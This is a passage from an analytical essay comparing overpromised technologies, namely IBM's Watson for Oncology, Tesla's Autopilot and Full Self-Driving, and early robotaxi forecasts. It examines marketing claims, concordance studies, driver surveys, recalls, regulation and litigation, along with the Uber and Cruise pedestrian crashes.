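In July 2018 STAT obtained parts of two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had given a year earlier. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports on them. The presentations and the 2017 investigation make it possible to compare IBM's statements with what the company knew or could have known.

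| What IBM said | What reporters and internal documents showed |
|---|---|
| A sales representative said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. | Watson created no new knowledge. Its recommendations came from Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. |
| Deborah DiSanzo, head of Watson Health, said "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. | The data did not determine the recommendations. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. |
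| IBM's website stated in February 2017 that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". | Training used invented patients. By July 2017 there were 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. |
| DiSanzo said in June 2017 that doctors would "revolt" if she took Watson away. | One of that summer's presentations quoted a doctor in Florida whose hospital could not use it for most cases. |

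Memorial Sloan Kettering defended training Watson on hypothetical patients. The trainers had started with historical records in 2014, but standards of care changed so fast that the records reflected outdated treatments. Some outside experts thought hypothetical cases could work if they resembled real ones. The stronger objection is that IBM misdescribed the training. In spring 2018, John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, still told an audience that it had taken in data on all of the hospital's historical patients and their results.

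The presentations also stated that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the one example STAT described, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns doctors not to give the drug to patients with serious bleeding because it can cause fatal haemorrhage.

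Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this recommendation arose during system testing and that no real patient received it. STAT reported that the documents did not mention harm to any patient. The evidence shows that Watson could give dangerous advice and that IBM executives knew this while they promoted it, but not that the advice injured anyone. It is unclear whether any of the other unsafe recommendations concerned real people.

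Readers could easily miss the distinction. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), a briefing for hospital managers, reported the hospital's explanation in the body. A manager who read only the headline would probably have pictured real patients and overestimated the documented harm.

### What agreement with doctors measures

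IBM's scientific case for the product rested mainly on concordance studies, in which researchers entered patients' details into Watson and counted how often its advice matched the treatment the hospital's doctors had chosen. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 such studies in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. Most of the studies counted a match if Watson had rated the doctors' choice green or orange. The table shows five of the studies, along with the stricter count.

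| Country and cancer | Patients | Green or orange | Green only |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 93% | 62% |
| South Korea, stomach | 65 | 87.7% | 41.5% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 69.4% | 25.1% |
| South Korea, colorectal | 656 | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| China, stomach | 235 | 54.5% | 43.0% |

How often Watson agreed with doctors depends heavily on what counts as agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled seven studies that reported every category of Watson's advice, with 1,738 patients. Watson rated the doctors' choice green ("recommended") for 55% of patients and orange ("for consideration") for 29%, so the agreement rate is 55% if only green counts and 84% if orange counts too. Watson advised against the doctors' choice for nearly 10% of patients and did not offer it as an option for about 6%.

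Rates also varied widely within a single study. One Chinese study in the review found 96% agreement on ovarian cancer and 12% on stomach cancer, though it had only 24 patients with the first and 42 with the second. Local prescribing and insurance coverage explain some of the disagreement. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that 55 of the 235 stomach cancer patients in the table had received a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson did not include. If Watson had offered it, agreement would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurance system began to pay for newer biologic drugs, because Watson kept recommending the older ones.

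Even a high rate of agreement with doctors is weak evidence that patients benefit. Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best treatment, that doctors choose it for 80 of them, and that Watson agrees with the doctors on 80 patients. Watson could be right for all 100 patients if it matched the 80 correct choices and found the best treatment for the other 20. It could also be right for only 60 if it matched 60 correct choices and repeated all 20 mistakes. A tool that always agreed with the doctors could save them time but couldn't improve their decisions.

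Tian and colleagues also compared survival. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the rest. This does not show that using Watson helped patients, because the hospital's doctors had chosen every treatment before two physicians entered the cases into Watson. Agreement was also higher for early cancers (77% at stage I) than for the most advanced (48% at stage IV), and patients with early cancer live longer anyway. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for stage, but other differences between the groups could still explain it. For example, some of the non-matching patients took apatinib, a drug that doctors in China use against metastatic stomach cancer when earlier treatments have failed. Only a trial that gave some doctors access to Watson and withheld it from others could have settled whether using it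 helped patients.

IBM never ran a randomised trial of Watson before selling it. Norden told STAT in 2017 that the company should not have had to, and compared Watson to parachutes, which nobody tests in randomised trials. In an internal presentation that June, he gave another reason, warning that a rigorous study could be embarrassing or seriously damage the business. He described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". STAT noted in 2017 that all but one of the studies then available came from paying customers, had IBM staff among their authors, or both. Studies with such ties could still produce unflattering results. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) lists several IBM employees as co-authors, and the Thai figures in Wu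 and colleagues' review put agreement on breast cancer at only 59.5%.

### Whether the marketing failed more than the technology

Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager who has written books about the company, told STAT that IBM had "turned the marketing engine loose" without controlling how it built the product. On this view, unrealistic expectations hid some real achievements.

Several doctors supported this. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India said that, for most patients, Watson took seconds to reach the same decision that a board of 20 physicians took a week to reach. He added that for every case the board discussed, there were five it had no time for. Watson may have been most useful at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where general doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. If IBM had described the product as the opinion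 of a few New York specialists, for use where no specialist was available, it would have made a smaller promise that it could largely keep.

But the technology also had faults. Norden's documents describe Watson giving advice that contradicted national guidelines, and employees privately calling the product "very limited". Less famous programs agreed with doctors more often in similar tests. EasyOncology, a German program that follows a decision tree drawn from clinical guidelines, agreed with doctors on 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer patients in Wu and colleagues' review, counting options for consideration as agreement. OncoDoc2, a French program of the same type, agreed on 91.7% of 1,624 breast cancer patients. Both programs had an advantage because they were tested in their own countries, on doctors who used the same guidelines. Still, their results suggest that software could give routine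 cancer advice, and that IBM had chosen an expensive way to do it.

The marketing also affected the product's development. IBM was already selling Watson around the world when Norden warned about a rigorous study, so such a study put existing sales at risk. A company that had promised less would have risked less by testing whether its product worked.

### Congress and the FDA

Regulators did not require IBM to run a clinical trial, and IBM lobbied against such a requirement. In early 2015 it told Congress that Watson was not a medical device like a pacemaker and should not need lengthy trials, as BenefitsPRO's *IBM fights Congress over Watson* (2015) reported. A draft bill by Fred Upton, a Republican congressman leading a broad effort to change drug and device regulation, would have classed tools like Watson as "health software" outside device regulation, according to Fierce Biotech's *How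 should IBM's Jeopardy-winning Watson be regulated?*. IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, but told STAT that only a fraction of this concerned health software, as Fierce Healthcare reported.

The resulting law, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, gave IBM part of what it wanted. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, sets out the four conditions that decision-support software must meet to avoid regulation as a device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily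 on them.

Watson could probably have met the first three conditions, but the fourth is harder to judge. A doctor could read the studies that Watson displayed, but its advice did not come from them, and Kang could not work out why it had recommended a taxane. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) asks whether Congress had set a workable standard, and whether such software can explain its recommendations in terms a doctor understands. Pilar Ossorio, a law professor, had told STAT that a company should have to prove safety and efficacy before selling a product like Watson.

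The FDA has since tightened and then loosened its interpretation of the law. Its 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation to qualify. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency was adding conditions the law did not contain and holding back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), software that gives a single recommendation can qualify, as can some software that calculates risk scores. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance never mentions AI and that the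 agency issued it without asking for public comment.

The FDA still regulates software that predicts how a patient will respond to a treatment, as well as software that lacks validation or draws on sources that are not well understood and accepted. IBM advertised that Watson would find the best treatment in patients' data, and software that did this would probably count as a medical device today. The version IBM delivered might qualify for the exemption, depending on how the FDA viewed Memorial Sloan Kettering's departures from national guidelines.

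The timeline gives little support to the idea that Watson's failure made policymakers distrust medical AI. Congress passed the exemption before the audit and STAT's investigations appeared, when Watson still looked promising. The FDA's stricter 2022 guidance came after the failure, but nothing connects the two, and the agency relaxed its position four years later. The FDA does worry about "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Watson would be a relevant example, but according to Cooley, the only source the FDA cites for this concern is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

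### What buyers, doctors and patients believed

Some of Watson's users misunderstood it in the way IBM's publicity encouraged. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The head of Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, believed it contained data on how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. Such beliefs can affect care. In an American study of 88 breast cancer cases that Wu and colleagues include, doctors who were new to breast cancer agreed with Watson 62.5% of the time before they saw its advice and 87.9% afterwards, while breast cancer experts stayed at 80.8%. The newcomers, who were least able to catch Watson's mistakes, may have learned from it or deferred to it too readily, and the study's measure cannot separate the two.

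Hospitals that tested Watson themselves tended to act on the results. Oncologists at a hospital in Copenhagen dropped it after agreeing with its advice in only about 33% of cases. Martijn van Oijen, a Dutch epidemiologist who criticised its dependence on one American hospital, still believed strongly in AI for cancer care. Soon after the audit, the University of Texas was looking for new partners in "cognitive computing", and did not exclude IBM. Advisory Board's consultants concluded that hospitals should make vendors prove their products on the hospital's own data, but still expected the benefits of medical AI to be "enormous". All these people lowered their opinion of one product, or of sellers' claims, without giving up on the technology. The evidence roughly justified that response, although people who evaluate AI for a living may be unusually favourable towards it.

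Early criticism did not obviously deter buyers either. In September 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. By July 2018, after STAT's first investigation, IBM put the number at 230. Both figures are IBM's and may not measure the same thing. In January 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's core data and analytics to Francisco Partners. *Watson Health sold for parts, telehealth lobbying surges, and another Nightingale* (Ross, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) described the sale as the end of a dark chapter. The purchase included data on 270 million Americans, which the buyer could use regardless of Watson's ability to advise on cancer.

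The warnings in this case also remained credible when Watson fell short of what was promised. Ossorio had cautioned that Watson might learn the biases of a hospital with mostly affluent patients, and a physicians' group had called for outside checks on unregulated medical AI. Both feared that doctors would rely on software nobody had properly tested. The internal documents made that fear more reasonable, much as the failure of expert systems had strengthened Parnas's case.

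There is much less evidence about patients. Interviews, purchases and regulations show how hospitals and officials behaved, but not whether patients came to trust medical AI less. To detect an effect of Watson, a survey would need to have asked comparable groups the same question before September 2017 and after July 2018. It would also need to have recorded who had heard of Watson's troubles, because a general fall in trust could have many causes. A survey that began after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, cannot provide the missing earlier measurement, and its respondents would probably be thinking of chatbots.

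Chatbots are also a very different technology, so Watson's failure is weak evidence about them. In a Swiss study of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Wu and colleagues report 93% agreement with doctors on 171 prostate cancer patients. Newer models have long since surpassed both. The 93% figure has the same limits as Watson's concordance rates and doesn't show that patients would do better.

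## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Watson's advice reached patients only through a doctor, but Tesla's software steers a moving car, so a driver who overestimates it may have only a few seconds to correct a mistake. Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, released its Autopilot system in October 2015. A year later it began selling a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), although no Tesla on sale could drive itself.

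### What the driver still has to do

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which a human must supervise, are Level 2, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. A Level 4 car drives itself in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 car does so everywhere.

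Most Level 2 systems combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to notice whatever the software misses and take over at once. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, note that these systems can let the car drift out of its lane, miss an object ahead or suddenly stop helping. Drivers also find it hard to concentrate when the software does most of the driving, so a system that usually drives well can make them less ready to take over when it fails.

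FSD also steers on city streets and recognises stop signs and traffic lights. The version Tesla sells to car owners is still driver assistance, and the company now calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

### The promises and their dates

Musk made most of the claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), a decision in a lawsuit by buyers, records all the promises in the table except the robotaxi forecast, which Musk made at an investor event.

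| Date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | In two years, an owner in Los Angeles will be able to summon a car from New York. | Tesla had not delivered this by August 2025. |
| October 2016 | Every new Tesla has the hardware for Level 5. | Musk later said that many cars would need a new computer. |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017. | Tesla gave no such demonstration in 2017. |
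| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020. | Tesla's first robotaxi rides began in June 2025, in one city. |
| May 2019 | Tesla will make the cross-country trip in 2019, and every FSD owner will be able to do the same. | Neither happened in 2019. |

Tesla's website claimed from October 2016 to August 2024 that its cars had the hardware needed to drive themselves. One version said that, given the right software, they could do so "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". Buyers could not check this because the software needed to test it did not exist. On an earnings call for 2024, Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers of FSD buyers whose cars had its third-generation hardware, and said he was "kind of glad" so few people had bought the package.

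Tesla posted a video in October 2016 of one of its cars driving itself, and the video was still on its website in August 2025. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Autopilot's software, testified in 2022 that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a test car had hit a fence during attempts to show it parking. In 2020 the researcher Liza Dixon coined the word "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for publicity of this kind, which makes a vehicle seem more autonomous than it is.

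In its defence, Tesla can point to promotional material suggesting that FSD would arrive only after testing and regulatory approval. But the buyers' lawyers presented evidence that the company had never applied to deploy a car above Level 2 in California, a necessary step towards that approval.

Customers did not necessarily stop believing Tesla's promises when it missed its dates. Thomas LoSavio, who leads the buyers' lawsuit, paid $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and FSD in early 2017 and expected the car to drive itself within a year or two. He alleges that he discovered the deception only in April 2022, after all the dates in the table had passed. This is one buyer's account, and people who sue for fraud often have a legal reason to say they discovered it late.

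### What Tesla offers in late 2026

Tesla now runs cars without a driver. Its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, at first carried safety monitors, but by August 2026 the fleet appeared to be operating without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles with no monitor in the car. The total had been 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) also notes the sharp rise in six weeks.

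The total is growing fast but is still small. Musk forecast a fleet of a million cars for 2020, which would have covered a million miles if each car had driven one mile. The total is also too small to show much about fatal crashes, since there is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. Tesla's rival Waymo is some 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

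Tesla does not yet let privately owned cars drive without supervision. In February 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles stated that Teslas with Autopilot and FSD "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla has said that the Cybercab, its robotaxi with no steering wheel, may reach customers by the end of the year. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that buyers will not be able to use it, presumably because of the supervision requirement.

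People who doubted Musk's dates were right, but Tesla did eventually run a driverless car, so the missed dates did not show that it never would. His promises were poor evidence about timing and little evidence about what would eventually be possible.

### What drivers infer from a name

The best evidence that a sales claim lowers perceived risk comes from a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018, described in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Interviewers gave each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was on. They did not mention the car brands or explain what the systems did. About 800 drivers answered for each name. The table shows some of the results, taken from *Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh, 2019).

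| Activity judged safe | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
| Talking on a cellphone | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
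| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Each driver heard randomly chosen names, so the differences between columns must come from the names or from chance. With about 800 answers per name, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points in the first row, where "Autopilot" leads the next name by 15. The gap for napping is much smaller in absolute terms, at roughly 48 people against 24, but still larger than chance would usually produce.

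The name "Autopilot" explains only part of the 48%. Even under "Traffic Jam Assist", the most modest of the five names, 21% of drivers thought it safe to let go of the wheel. Some people apparently expect a lot from any automation, and the name "Autopilot" raises those expectations.

A name can also make a system seem less capable than it is. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, on suitable roads and with a camera checking that the driver was looking ahead. Yet only 27% of those who heard its name thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The study intentionally had drivers judge the systems by name, and the names were a poor guide to what the systems could do.

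### Tesla's objection and the survey of owners

In a reply printed in Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot's capabilities; Tesla disagrees*, Tesla said the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners", or of people who had used Autopilot. The company said that it gave owners clear instructions before and during use, and that the car would not run Autopilot for the rest of a trip if the driver stopped paying attention. It added that anyone who opposed the name "Autopilot" should presumably also oppose "automobile".

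The first point is correct, and Teoh found that few of the drivers had used such systems. It would be a good defence if owners understood the systems better. Mueller and colleagues, who also worked for IIHS, surveyed 604 regular users of three systems between January and November 2021, including 202 who used Autopilot. The next table compares the answers of Autopilot users with those of the drivers who had only heard the name.

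| Activity judged safe | Heard the name "Autopilot" (2018) | Autopilot users, system on (2021) | The same users, system off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking hands off the wheel | 48% | 47% for a few seconds, 29% for longer | 11% for a few seconds, 2% for longer |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 51% | 27% |
| Talking on a cellphone | 34% | 38% | 9% |
| Texting | 16% | 32% | 3% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 16% | 3% |
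| Sleeping | 6% | 7% | 3% |

Owners were about as likely as other drivers to approve of taking their hands off the wheel, and twice as likely to approve of texting. Forty-two percent said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road. These figures are no evidence that experience and instructions had corrected the impression the name creates.

The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different wording, and Mueller and colleagues left out people who almost never used their system, some of whom may have avoided it because they distrusted it. A few answers are also hard to take seriously, since 3% of Autopilot users said that sleeping was safe with the system switched off. If those people were joking or careless, the 7% figure for approving of sleeping with it on is also too high.

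Tesla's other claim, that the car enforces attention, is partly true. In the survey, 39% of Autopilot users said the system had at some point shut off and would not restart during a drive, though some of them were describing an ordinary deactivation. Among Autopilot users who had been doing something else when reminded to pay attention, 36% said they did such things less often as a result, but 19% said they did them more often.

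The survey also suggests that the name "Autopilot" is not the main influence on owners, because Cadillac's customers were more relaxed than Tesla's. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 74% thought it safe to let go of the wheel for a few seconds, and 53% were comfortable not watching the road, compared with only 12% of Nissan's customers. Super Cruise does allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but they must still watch the road.

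IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing both contributed, and mentions Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clapped along to a song. Mueller and colleagues caution that their data cannot separate the effects of the systems from differences between their buyers. Autopilot users, for example, were younger than Super Cruise users. The randomised name study shows that the name "Autopilot" changes the first impression of people who know nothing else about the system. It is unknown how much of that effect remains after years of ownership.

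### Crash investigations and recalls

Some drivers trusted Autopilot to drive on its own. By mid-2019, the National Transportation Safety Board had examined three fatal Tesla crashes, one in California and two in Florida in which the car hit the side of a tractor-trailer. The board's preliminary finding on the most recent crash, in March 2019, was that Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) said the same was true of the other two.

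The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can seek recalls, opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because a test version of FSD could break traffic laws at intersections. That December it recalled about two million, nearly every car it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla addressed both recalls with software updates, and the Autopilot update strengthened warnings to inattentive drivers.

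When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, which is close to what Teoh's survey had found. The agency then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

These investigations show that overreliance on Autopilot has killed people, but not that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. That would require comparing crash rates with and without it on similar roads. According to Mueller and colleagues, the evidence on whether Level 2 systems improve safety is mixed. Drivers may therefore be right that Autopilot makes them safer if they keep watching the road, but they are wrong if they think it lets them stop watching.

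### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and they can lose their licences for false advertising. According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a 2021 claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

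An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the department. The judge wrote that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The sentence on the website is ambiguous in this way, because "designed to" can describe what a system does or what its makers hope it will do one day. The cars could not do what the sentence described when it appeared.

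The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty. It did not immediately suspend either licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot", with a 30-day ban on sales if it refused. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD. It dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California and avoided any suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

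The department had objected to how Tesla described its product, and its director praised California's "supportive innovation marketplace" when announcing the decision. Officials responded to the overpromise by correcting that description without opposing automated driving itself, much as the hospitals that dropped Watson remained interested in medical AI.

### The Benavides verdict

Juries have seldom judged Tesla's claims, because the company usually settles. The main exception is a case about a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected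 the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed him alone, arguing that he had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. The split suggests that the jurors thought McGee was mostly at fault but did not think his carelessness excused Tesla.

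In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society. At least some policymakers, then, worry more about deterring the technology than about how Tesla promoted it.

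Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a February 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck at about 70 miles per hour, killing Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim based partly on Musk's public statements to go forward. The parties reached a confidential settlement in September 2026, so no jury would decide whether those statements had deceived the driver.

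### Investors, buyers and the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read Musk's statements more generously. In December 2025 it rejected a lawsuit by investors who said he had exaggerated the technology's safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges held that Musk had not claimed the software drove more safely than a human. Since Tesla had said the software needed a "fully attentive driver", they took him to mean that a driver is safer with the technology than without it. An investor reading Tesla's disclosures might well understand him that way, but the surveys suggest that many drivers did not.

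The buyers' lawsuit depended on which claims buyers had seen. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Californians who had paid for FSD to sue as a class, which required them to show that virtually all of them had encountered the same allegedly false statement. She ruled that they had not shown this for the cross-country promise, because Musk's posts about it in 2017 and 2019 had drawn only about 300 and 2,000 reactions. She accepted that they had shown it for the hardware claim. Because Tesla does not use traditional advertising or independent dealers, she thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on FSD had read the page about it on Tesla's website. She excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because that package did not need full self-driving to work, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims,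 Judge Rules* (2025) reports.

On 16 October 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges undid her decision, so for now the buyers cannot pursue the lawsuit as a group. The judges held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* likewise attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that all the buyers saw the same statement on the website. The judges did not decide whether the hardware claim was true. Tesla denies misleading anyone, and the lawsuit continues.

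A researcher measuring how Tesla's promises changed beliefs would face the same difficulty as the court. A promise can reach people through a website, a video, a news story or a friend, and few will remember years later which one persuaded them. Lin's inference is plausible for people who paid for FSD, but much less so for the wider public, whose fear of self-driving cars has been tracked in polls for a decade. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and to clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising.

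## Driverless cars: missed dates, crashes and a decade of polls

Tesla was one of many companies that forecast self-driving cars in the 2010s. Most of the others wanted to build and run taxis using driverless cars, which drive within a defined area with no human supervising from the driver's seat. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has polled Americans since 2016 on whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Researchers can use these polls to compare the timing of broken promises and crashes with changes in fear, which they cannot do for expert systems or Watson.

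### The industry's forecasts

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years. | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. |
| August 2013 | Nissan: it will sell several affordable self-driving models by 2020. | In 2020 Nissan sold only driver assistance. |
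| August 2016 | Ford: it will mass-produce a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing by 2021. | Ford produced no such car, and Argo AI, the start-up it backed, closed in 2022. |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft's president: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years. | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. |
| November 2017 | General Motors: its Cruise division will run driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022. |
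| March 2018 | Waymo: it will have up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day, by about 2020. | Waymo had fewer than 1,000 cars in 2020. |

The companies missed all these dates, most of which fell between 2019 and 2021. Some engineers had expected this. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said nobody in the car or computer industries was close to building a car that could drive itself everywhere.

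Some forecasts were closer than others. Brin's was about three years too early, while Ford and Lyft abandoned their own projects. Waymo was right about the technology but far too optimistic about how fast it would spread. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That is a little over 70,000 a day, or about 7% of its forecast for 2020.

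### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between several labels, including bicycle. Every time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The company had cut the crew of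 each car from two people to one.

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that its cars were regularly in accidents. The safety board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests there. Uber sold the division in 2020, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

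Uber had put a safety driver in the car because the software was unfinished, so the crash was not a case of a finished product falling short of what was promised. It was good evidence that Uber tested its cars carelessly, but much weaker evidence about companies with different software and procedures.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise made a bolder safety claim in July 2023, when it bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, was warning at the time that driverless taxis were not ready and were getting in the way of her crews. In August a state commission nevertheless allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across the city at all hours.

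On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly registered a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

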